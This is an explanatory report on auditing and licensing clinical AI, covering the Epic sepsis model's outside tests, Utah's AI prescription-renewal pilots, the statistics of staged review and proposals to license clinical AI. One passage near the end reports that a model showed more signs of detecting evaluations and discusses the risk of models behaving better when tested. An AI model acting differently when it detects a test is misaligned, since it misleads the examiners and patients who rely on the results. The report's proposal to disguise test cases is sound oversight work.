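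The protection is weaker if the same person gives both the unaided and the AI-assisted opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone and then reconsidered with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Recording an opinion first also takes as long as working without AI, so it makes most sense where mistakes are dangerous. But it leaves a record of the clinician's unaided judgement, which a hospital needs to tell whether her skill is declining.

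Hospitals can also plant errors among an AI's outputs, count how many a reviewer catches, and withdraw the rest before they affect a patient. If the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, she may otherwise approve dozens of outputs in a row without seeing a mistake, and nobody will know whether she would have noticed one. Britain's screening programme already tests its mammogram readers on sets of cases with known answers through a scheme called PERFORMS, and AuntMinnie reports that researchers have proposed it as a model for checking AI too. Small tests give imprecise results, since a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The experiments on automation bias used planted errors to measure the problem, so they do not show that planting them makes reviewers more alert.

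The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that rushed clinicians have little time for the oversight that current rules rely on them to provide, especially in poorly funded hospitals (*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). A clinician who must approve 200 outputs in an hour has 18 seconds for each, less than the British readers spent on a mammogram with no marks. Limiting how many she reviews per hour would give her more time for each, but the hospital would have to employ more reviewers or leave more of the AI's work unchecked.

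Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can also reduce automation bias. Accountability is more useful when reviewers learn how their decisions turned out. As in audit and feedback, a reviewer should see which of the AI's errors she accepted and which of its correct answers she changed. The hospital therefore has to follow up the cases she approved as well as those in which she overruled the AI.

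## Auditing clinical AI in use and widening its independence by stages, from 2021 to now

When a hospital buys an AI system, the developer's accuracy figures are often the only ones it has. An outside test in 2021 showed how misleading those figures can be. It examined a tool that warns of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that an infection can cause. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, had released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. The tool scored each patient's risk from data already in the record and alerted staff when the score was high.

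### A sepsis model tested from outside

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model for nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, where 0.5 is chance (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

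The study's senior author said that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The researchers also ignored any score that came after a clinician had intervened. This mattered because the tool used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards looks accurate in a statistical test but gives her no new information.

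In other outside tests, the tool's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on their own past patients using a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, setting the threshold for each system at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases analysed.

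| Health system | Threshold score | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the right threshold varied so much between sites that Michigan would miss far more patients if it used Emory's. The last column shows another weakness. The new version can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. At Michigan, the threshold caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or 42% of the total.

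The study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a clinician to order both, which helps make the alert appear correct. This problem affects any audit of an AI already in use. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version, so the effect was probably small. They did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

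Hospitals have been slow to replace the old version. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### How often anyone keeps checking

Few clinical AI products have had this much outside testing. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Hospitals may have run tests that they never registered or published, but other buyers can't use those results to decide whether to buy the product.

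Recalls suggest that faults in AI medical devices often appear soon after release. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

A review of 12 clinical AI deployments found that nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil (2026) reports this result in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* but does not name the review or say which hospitals or kinds of AI it covered. The finding is also weaker than the title suggests, because a hospital may monitor a system without mentioning it in a paper about the launch. Even if the 12 were a random sample and the papers left nothing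 out, as many as 22% of all deployments could have such a mechanism.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent built into patients' records, whose operators combine clinicians' feedback with experiments and technical monitoring. But hospitals have little guidance on how to involve clinicians. Evans (2026) reviewed frameworks for developing and evaluating clinical decision support tools, and none suggested giving health professionals a part in monitoring after release.

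### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying to check a clinical AI from launch, starting with full human review and reducing it as cases accumulate. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for a company during a trial, and in January 2026 it made a 12-month agreement with the startup Doctronic (Deseret News, 2026). Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions from licensed clinicians for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

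A patient using the $4 service visits a website, confirms her identity and answers a chatbot's questions about her medicines and medical history. The system looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers her to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

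Accounts of the stages differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors check the AI's output before it takes effect for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a doctor verifying the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random check of about 10% of prescriptions. If 250 patients renewed one prescription each, doctors would see little more than one renewal per drug on average, whereas 250 renewals per class would test each class separately.

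On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that called for the programme's immediate suspension. The board complained that the state had not consulted it and argued that only licensed practitioners should oversee refills. Even a routine renewal is a chance to notice that a patient needs a blood test, a different dose or no drug at all.

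The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that a physician approved every renewal in the first phase. It refused to stop the programme, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

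After five months, the state published results showing that the doctors who reviewed the AI's recommendations agreed with most of them (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Before the launch, Doctronic had said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time.

High agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most renewal requests are probably reasonable. If a doctor would approve 97 of 100 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with her 97% of the time but miss all three patients who needed her attention. The state would learn more from the share of unsuitable requests that the AI caught. The reviewing doctors also knew what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the agreement.

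Seven months into the pilot, the second phase, with checks on 10% of cases, had not begun, and the company said that many patients were returning to renew more prescriptions (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Repeat use shows that patients find the service convenient. The agreement expires in January 2027 unless the state extends it.

A second pilot goes further by letting an AI start a treatment. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's system began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla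 Health says it had treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months, but that count doesn't show how many got the right treatment. The Utah pilot is too recent to have produced useful results.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 cases. As with a hospital's random checks on routed cases, a clean record of $n$ cases only sets an upper limit on the error rate $p$, found by solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

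$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of such a record if the AI errs once in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.2% |

An AI that makes a serious error once in 200 cases would therefore probably make none in the first stage of Nolla's pilot, but would probably make at least one by the 500th case. An AI with no serious errors in 500 cases could still have a serious error rate of 0.6%, which would mean 600 in 100,000 prescriptions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A patient who gets the wrong acne cream can usually stop using it, while wrongly renewing a heart drug can put someone in hospital.

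These limits hold only if the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the error rate could be as high as 1.2% even after they find no errors in 500 cases, and an AI that errs once in 200 cases has a 29% chance of completing all 500 without a noticed error.

The arithmetic also holds only if later patients resemble the early ones, and people who try a new online service first may be younger and healthier than those who follow. An AI that is reliable on average can also be wrong every time about one drug. Suppose a drug accounts for one in 200 renewals and the AI always overlooks the blood test it requires. There is a 29% chance that the first 250 renewals don't include the drug, in which case even careful reviewers could not find the fault.

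Once full review ends, errors take longer to find. Suppose an AI issues 500 prescriptions a week and errs in one of every 200, and a doctor checks 20 a week. The doctor will take ten weeks on average to find the first error, and by then the AI will have made about 25. The number of cases checked matters much more than the percentage. At the same error rate, checking 10% of 200 weekly prescriptions would find errors no faster, because that is also only 20 cases.

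### When the model changes

A clean record applies only to the version of the AI that produced it. If a company updates its model after 500 cases, the new version may fix some errors and introduce others, and none of those 500 cases tested it. Treating each update as a new system would be safest, but if a company released updates every month, its AI might never leave the first stage.

One compromise is to run the new version on stored cases and have doctors examine those where its decision differs from the old version's. If it differs on 10 of 500 cases, they need to examine only those 10. But even if it agrees on all 500, it could still differ on up to 0.6% of future cases. Replaying cases also works less well for a chatbot that interviews patients, because a new version may ask different questions and the stored conversation can't show how the patient would have answered them.

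A hospital can instead run the new version silently alongside the old one, recording its decisions on live patients without acting on them. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models this way before either influenced care, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. They ran only the old version silently, after the new one had taken over.

Evidence about a clinical AI system can go out of date even if the developer doesn't update the system. New patients or equipment can cause this, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds changes in coding systems and clinical practice. For example, if a hospital changes how it records drug allergies, a prescribing model may read the wrong field. The hospital should then repeat some of its tests.

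### What regulators require and propose

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. This reporting works best when a device visibly fails. If an AI misses a cancer and the patient falls ill a year later, perhaps no one will connect the illness to the AI's error.

The FDA also controls updates. Manufacturers normally need a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety, but since 2022 they have been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. In draft guidance in January 2025, the agency encouraged developers to include a plan for monitoring performance after release, and in September it asked the public how best to measure AI devices in real use.

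A petition that the FDA opened to public comment in December 2025 would rely more heavily on monitoring. According to Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?*, it proposes allowing certain radiology tools to be updated without repeated FDA review if ongoing oversight took its place. Rad AI sells radiology software, so it has an interest in the outcome. The proposal could make sense if monitoring could find a bad update quickly, but with a sample as small as 20 cases a week, finding one would often take months.

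Since June 2025, Britain has required manufacturers to monitor their medical devices more actively. An independent commission set up by the device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has since proposed going further. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, 73% of which disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

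The commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, include a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). The commission also wants patients to get useful AI sooner. A staged rollout could help with both monitoring and earlier access by letting a few hospitals start early while they collect evidence for the rest. The recommendations are not yet law, and the government will respond separately (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026).

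Neither country's rules specify exactly how much a hospital should check or when it can stop. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers still need to work out which measures should trigger action, and how to audit a model when the right answers arrive late or only for some patients.

### Designing an audit

Medicine's audit cycle is a starting point for auditing clinical AI. Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a week without a doctor. The people auditing it should write down what counts as a serious error before they begin, such as renewing a drug that interacts dangerously with another. If they decide afterwards, they may be tempted to excuse the errors they find. The system also has to keep a record of every case, including the information the AI had and which version made the decision.

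The auditors then take a random sample of the renewals the AI approved alone, including those where it was most confident. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, warns that ad hoc review alone is likely to miss important failures and that clinicians who have to review every message will tire and make mistakes.

A purely random sample will contain few examples of rare drugs, so auditors should sample those more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose common drugs make up 95% of renewals and rare ones 5%. The auditors check 200 of each and find one serious error among the common drugs (0.5%) and eight among the rare ones (4%). The overall error rate is

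$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 4\% \approx 0.7\%$$

Dividing nine errors by 400 cases would give 2.3%, more than three times too high. The separate rates are also useful because the hospital could send all requests for the rare drugs to a doctor and let the AI continue with the rest.

The assessors should decide each case before they learn what the AI did. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests a similar check for AI tools that write up consultations, in which clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before they read the AI's. For prescriptions, the auditors could mix in requests that the AI passed to a doctor, so that assessors can't assume the AI approved every request they see. The developer should not choose or pay the assessors. Two assessors should independently judge some of the same cases, because an error rate means little if they can't agree on what an error is.

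Assessors can judge only what is in the record, so the audit also needs to follow what happens to patients. For example, it could compare their hospital admissions over the next 90 days with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. This would show harm that no assessor foresaw, but if the normal admission rate were 2%, detecting a rise to 2.5% would take about 13,800 patients in each group, assuming an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% significance level. The weekly case review therefore has to catch most problems long before the comparison includes enough patients.

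Finally, someone needs a rule for stopping the AI and the power to enforce it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, gives a radiology example in which senior radiologists and safety staff can restrict an AI, suspend it or require an update. They should agree on the rule before they see any results, when nobody has yet had to explain poor performance.

One simple rule would be to pause the AI if assessors find three or more serious errors in 500 sampled cases. This rule would pause an AI with a true serious error rate of 1% 88% of the time, but it would also pause one with an acceptable rate of 0.2% 8% of the time. At 100 sampled cases a week, auditors would need five weeks to collect 500, during which an AI with a 1% rate would make about 50 serious errors. Auditors could detect a problem sooner with a running score like the one for surgeons. Any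 death that the AI may have caused should lead to an immediate pause, whatever the error count.

Patients can still get their medicine during a pause, because the AI can return to the previous stage, where a doctor approves each renewal. An AI should get more independence when its audited error rate is low enough, not when it reaches its 100th or 500th case. A case count shows only that time has passed, as a resident's completed years once did. The added independence should cover only the audited task, much as a trainee with an EPA may treat appendicitis without supervision but not bowel cancer.

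If the developer fixes the fault that caused a pause, the corrected model is a new version and has to rebuild part of its record. This could take months, which gives the company a reason to describe its changes as minor, so the auditors should decide how much retesting each change needs.

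## Proposals to license clinical AI as clinicians are licensed, from 2025 to now

An audit like this happens only if a hospital or a state decides to run one. Since 2025, American doctors and policy researchers have proposed making outside checks compulsory by licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. An AI would have to pass examinations and treat its first patients under supervision, and a regulator could revoke its licence.

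The FDA regulates clinical AI as a medical device. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks. Device review suits a tool that flags suspicious lung lesions, because reviewers can test it on scans with known diagnoses. But a language model can discuss any disease, and nobody can test every possible conversation. It is also hard to say who is responsible for a mistake, because one company may have built the underlying model, a second adapted it and a third added plug-ins. Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval.

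### Examinations, supervised practice and renewal

Bressman and colleagues propose testing an AI on each skill it is meant to have, then having it treat patients under supervision in an accredited health system, a stage they compare to a residency. The licence would list what the AI may do, for which patients and with how much supervision. Each hospital could set tighter limits than the licence does and switch the AI off if its local results fell below a set level. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, the AI would take updated tests every year, and a board would review its results in patient care. The board could put the AI on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it would publish a list of the models it had disciplined.

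Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run the scheme, but they also suggest dividing the work among existing bodies. The FDA would assess each AI before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. Health systems with AI expertise would run the pilots, and state medical boards would handle discipline. Those boards are used to investigating individual doctors, so they would need staff who can examine software.

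In April 2026 the health policy researcher Alon Bergman, the physician Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar proposal in JAMA. According to an excerpt posted by Hodges (2026) in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, it covers AI that decides on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it would apply to a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then see a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would be licensed for certain tasks in that setting. The licence might, for example, let it take a patient's history and suggest what to do next, but require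 a clinician for any prescription.

The licence would last one or two years. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers, and its certification would bind the states. The states would still enforce the rules and decide which tasks AI may do.

Supervision is hardest to arrange where the AI would be most useful. A centre with no doctors would need someone elsewhere to review the AI's cases. The accredited health systems in Bressman's proposal have plenty of doctors, but their patients may differ from a rural clinic's, so good results might not carry over. Bergman himself cites Epic's sepsis model as a reason to test every AI on local patients. A developer might therefore need two pilots, one where the supervisors are and another where the AI will work.

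Bergman argues that helping existing doctors see more patients can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, and that only AI working with little or no supervision can. The shortage is a reason to want such an AI and affects how high the pass mark should be, but it doesn't show that one is safe. A patient who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment might be better off with an AI slightly worse than the median doctor, while a patient with a good doctor nearby would not.

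Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed the same three stages in JAMA Health Forum. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that they want AI to take traditional certification examinations, practise under expert clinicians, and undergo retraining and recertification. They call this an oversight mechanism rather than a regulatory scheme. They leave open who would run it, but it could be the FDA or a new public-private national board with the power to certify an AI and withdraw its certificate. The choice matters because Google develops medical AI. If companies helped to fund and run the board that examines their products, its decisions would be less independent.

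Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's advisory committee on digital health, told Craven that the proposal reflected an important shift, because generative AI changes over time and needs continuing checks. She wanted the technology tested in community clinics, home care and virtual care as well as academic hospitals. She also thought it unrealistic to ask overworked clinicians to check every output, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on them to supervise AI.

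Federal officials are considering some of these ideas. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. American states have traditionally regulated the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates products.

### A licence for a function or for a company

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a policy against licensing AI as a physician. In October 2026 it published a framework for AI agents that take over clinical functions. Under the framework, an AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework is built around four questions, which cover what an AI may do, in which situations, and who is accountable.

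Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) points out that a footnote in the AMA's framework defines "licensure" as permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity. An AI with good evidence on renewing blood pressure drugs could get permission to renew them, but would need new evidence before it could start patients on them. The AMA can't grant or withdraw this permission itself, so the framework will matter only if regulators or hospitals adopt it.

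The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir, has written a model bill that would instead license the company that operates the AI. The company would become a new type of healthcare provider and could bill for its services. At the highest level of autonomy, its AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. ALEC, an organisation that circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted a draft of the same bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate.

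Under version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a new company normally gets a provisional licence for at least two years. To get a full licence, it must show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician and meets the state's other safety benchmarks. A company that clearly meets them can apply early. During the provisional period, the state may, but need not, limit where the AI works and how many patients it sees, or require doctors to review a set number of cases.

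The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the company's plans need an ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, bonding, safety, reporting and compliance. This licence lasts until the state decides, for up to 90 days. An AI that saw 1,000 patients a week could treat almost 13,000 people in 90 days.

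The sworn statement is a self-assessment by the developer. An official can easily check whether a company has insurance, but whether its AI is safe is a matter of judgement, which is left to the company alone. The threat of prosecution for perjury should deter lying, but not honest overconfidence. The surgeons at Bristol, for example, could have truthfully sworn that they believed their results would improve.

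The Cicero Institute defends the deadline because, without one, officials could block an AI for years by not replying. It also argues that patients already use unregulated consumer apps, and that a licensed company would at least have to carry malpractice insurance. These are reasonable points, but a missed deadline is evidence about the state's staffing rather than about the AI. A state could deal with delay in other ways, such as paying an outside examiner to review overdue applications.

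The bill would also make it hard to tighten the rules later. Any rule that materially restricts what these companies' AI may do would need votes from six of the nine members of an advisory board, all appointed by the governor. Four members must be licensed clinicians and one represents the public, so those five together would still be one vote short. The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients, which may be hard to collect before patients are harmed.

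Some of the most vulnerable patients, including those who are terminally ill or live in areas short of doctors, would be exempt from the limits on location and patient numbers if they consented and a doctor referred them. These patients may have the most to gain from an AI, but the limits exist because its safety is still uncertain.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. One stated purpose of the bill is to protect public health rather than the economic interests of traditional health professions, and the AMA represents doctors whose work AI might take. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by the physician Azra Bihorac, argues that the bill's voting rule, insurance provisions and cap on damages plainly serve AI companies.

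### Five levels of autonomy

In November 2026, Liu and Liu proposed five levels of clinical autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples in the table apply these levels to a patient with high blood pressure.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information | Shows the patient's past readings |
| A1 | Gives advice | Suggests a higher dose |
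| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must approve | Writes the prescription and waits for the doctor |
| A3 | Acts within set limits without approval of each case | Renews the drug if recent readings are normal |
| A4 | Manages care over time and adapts it | Changes drugs and doses over several months |

The levels apply to a task in a particular workflow, so the same product could be at A3 for renewing a drug and A1 for starting one. Utah's prescription pilot is designed to move from A2, where a doctor approves every renewal, to A3. Liu and Liu would require evidence from the place where the AI is used before giving it more authority, and would take authority away if the conditions for safe use no longer held. They don't treat A4 as a goal, and think some tasks may be best left at A1 or A2.

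The line between A2 and A3 depends on how carefully people review. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be informed and specific to the case. If a doctor approves a queue of prescriptions without reading them, the AI is officially at A2 but works almost as it would at A3. A regulator would have to look at how long reviews take and how many errors they catch to know an AI's actual level.

The Cicero bill has a similar weakness. An AI that only advises, even one that advises patients directly, needs no licence unless the condition is critical or urgent. An unlicensed chatbot could suggest that a woman with diabetes change her treatment, and the bill would treat the decision as hers. Trained radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the automation bias experiments, so a patient with no medical training may well do the same.

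Liu and Liu illustrate their scheme with existing systems and invented cases. They acknowledge that independent researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level and whether the scheme improves care.

### What an examination shows about a model

Examiners can test a model far more thoroughly than they can test a doctor. Doctors' results on one case predict little about the next, so a reliable examination needs many cases, and a human candidate gets tired after a few hours. A model can answer 1,000 cases in an afternoon. Even if the correlation between cases were only 0.1, a test of that length would have a reliability of 0.99. Examiners can repeat the test after every update, and the developer can log every conversation with a patient. If a board learns that an AI gave dangerous advice about a drug, it can search the logs for everyone who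 received the same advice, which it could not do with a doctor's memory and handwritten notes.

However, examination questions may already be in a model's training data. If a model gets 80% of new questions right but 98% of those in its training data, it will score about 85% on an examination where 30% of the questions are in that data. Examiners can write new questions, but if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives them as soon as the test begins. Reliable retesting therefore requires a steady supply of new cases. Clinicians have to write these and agree on the answers, which takes more work than running the test.

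The pass mark in Bergman's proposal may also be too easy to reach. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 89% of a set of US licensing questions correctly, but when researchers removed the correct option from other medical questions, it usually picked a wrong one. The licensing examination no longer has candidates interview actors playing patients, so the supervised stage would have to test history-taking, one of the first tasks Bergman would license.

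Examinations written for people don't test skills that nearly everyone has. They don't check whether a new doctor can tell which of two lines in a picture is longer, because anyone who can pass medical school can almost certainly do that. A model may lack such skills. Gemma-3-27B did about as well on the Spanish examination's image questions without the images as with them, so a good score on those questions doesn't prove that a model can read a picture. A model that passed the licensing examination could still misread a photograph of a rash, so examiners would need to test basic skills separately.

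A single try at each question also can't show how consistent a model is. Imagine two models that are both right 97% of the time. One always fails the same three questions out of 100. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, so its chance of answering a given question correctly five times in a row is

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

A model that always fails certain tasks and one whose errors vary from run to run could harm about the same number of patients, but a licensing board should treat them differently. The first model's licence could exclude the tasks it always gets wrong. Excluding tasks would not help with the second, but its developer could run each case several times and send it to a clinician if the answers disagreed. A licensing examination should therefore repeat some questions, and vary their wording in case a model's answer depends on it.

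Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of detecting evaluations, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Similarly, the Dutch general practitioners in Rethans's study did much more for patients they knew were actors. The danger is that training has rewarded models for behaving well in situations that look like tests, and that this behaviour won't carry over to ordinary work.

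Signs that a model recognises a test don't prove that it behaves differently during one, and this evidence is not about medical care. But examiners can guard against that risk, as Rethans did, by making the test look like normal work. They could add invented patients to an AI's daily requests, with the same kinds of spelling mistakes, missing results and irrelevant details as real cases. If the AI did clearly worse on these than on the formal examination, the board should rely on the results from the disguised cases.

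### Copies, versions and discipline

A doctor's licence covers one person, while an AI's might cover thousands of copies. Suppose one doctor in 100 has a dangerous misunderstanding about a drug. Among 1,000 doctors, about ten will have it, and their colleagues may notice that they prescribe differently. If 1,000 clinics use the same model, the error will be in every copy or in none, and there may be no one nearby who prescribes differently. But the pooled records of 1,000 clinics could expose the error quickly, and one correction would fix every copy.

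An AI's licence is also harder to suspend because so many copies are in use. When a medical board suspends a doctor, her patients can usually see someone else. If it suspended an AI that many rural clinics used in place of doctors, thousands of patients could lose their only source of care on the same day. The board would therefore be under pressure to keep a faulty AI in use. Regulators could reduce that pressure by requiring each clinic to have a backup before the AI starts, such as a telehealth service with enough doctors to take over.

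A developer may also update its model between examinations. Bressman and colleagues propose that the AI be re-examined once a year. If the developer changes the model every month, 11 of every 12 versions will treat patients without having passed the examination. Under Bergman's longest licence, two years, 23 of every 24 would do so unless the monitoring included new tests. Doctors also change between examinations, but usually slowly, whereas an update could change what a model knows about every disease at once.

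The Cicero bill requires companies to keep a fixed record of every version of their system for two years, so that officials can replay its decision about a patient. But the bill excludes parts the company can't access, giving general-purpose language models as an example. In many products, such a model would do most of the clinical reasoning. If its maker replaced it, officials might be unable to reproduce a decision that harmed a patient.

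Discipline also works differently for AI, though some penalties carry over fairly well. Probation could mean that a doctor again approves every decision. But a doctor who fears losing her career has a reason to be careful with each patient, and a board can ask her to explain herself. Revoking an AI's licence puts pressure only on the people who build, sell and use it. A company could also put the same underlying model into a new product, so Bressman's public list of disciplined models would have to record which model each product contains.

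Much of the deterrent would therefore have to come from liability, which the proposals divide differently. Under Bressman's plan, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when the AI has a restricted licence or does high-risk work. Developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy, for example on low-risk tasks. Developers would have the weakest financial reason to prevent mistakes where mistakes do the most harm. Clinicians would be responsible for catching those mistakes, though the experiments on automation bias suggest they would often miss them.

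The AMA published its own proposal on 29 October. It would assign separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Nonalgorithmic reports that each party's share of responsibility would depend on its authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who has to approve hundreds of AI outputs an hour has little ability to prevent harm, so more of the responsibility should fall on the hospital that set the pace.

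The Cicero bill makes the licensed company liable to the patients it treats, but during the provisional period it caps damages for losses such as pain and suffering, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. It also requires malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, for example $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. A specialist might injure a few patients in a bad year. If one flaw in an AI seriously injured 100 patients, $3 million would come to $30,000 each. The bill does require the state to take the number of patients into account, and a state that passed it would need to set the required coverage much higher than the example.
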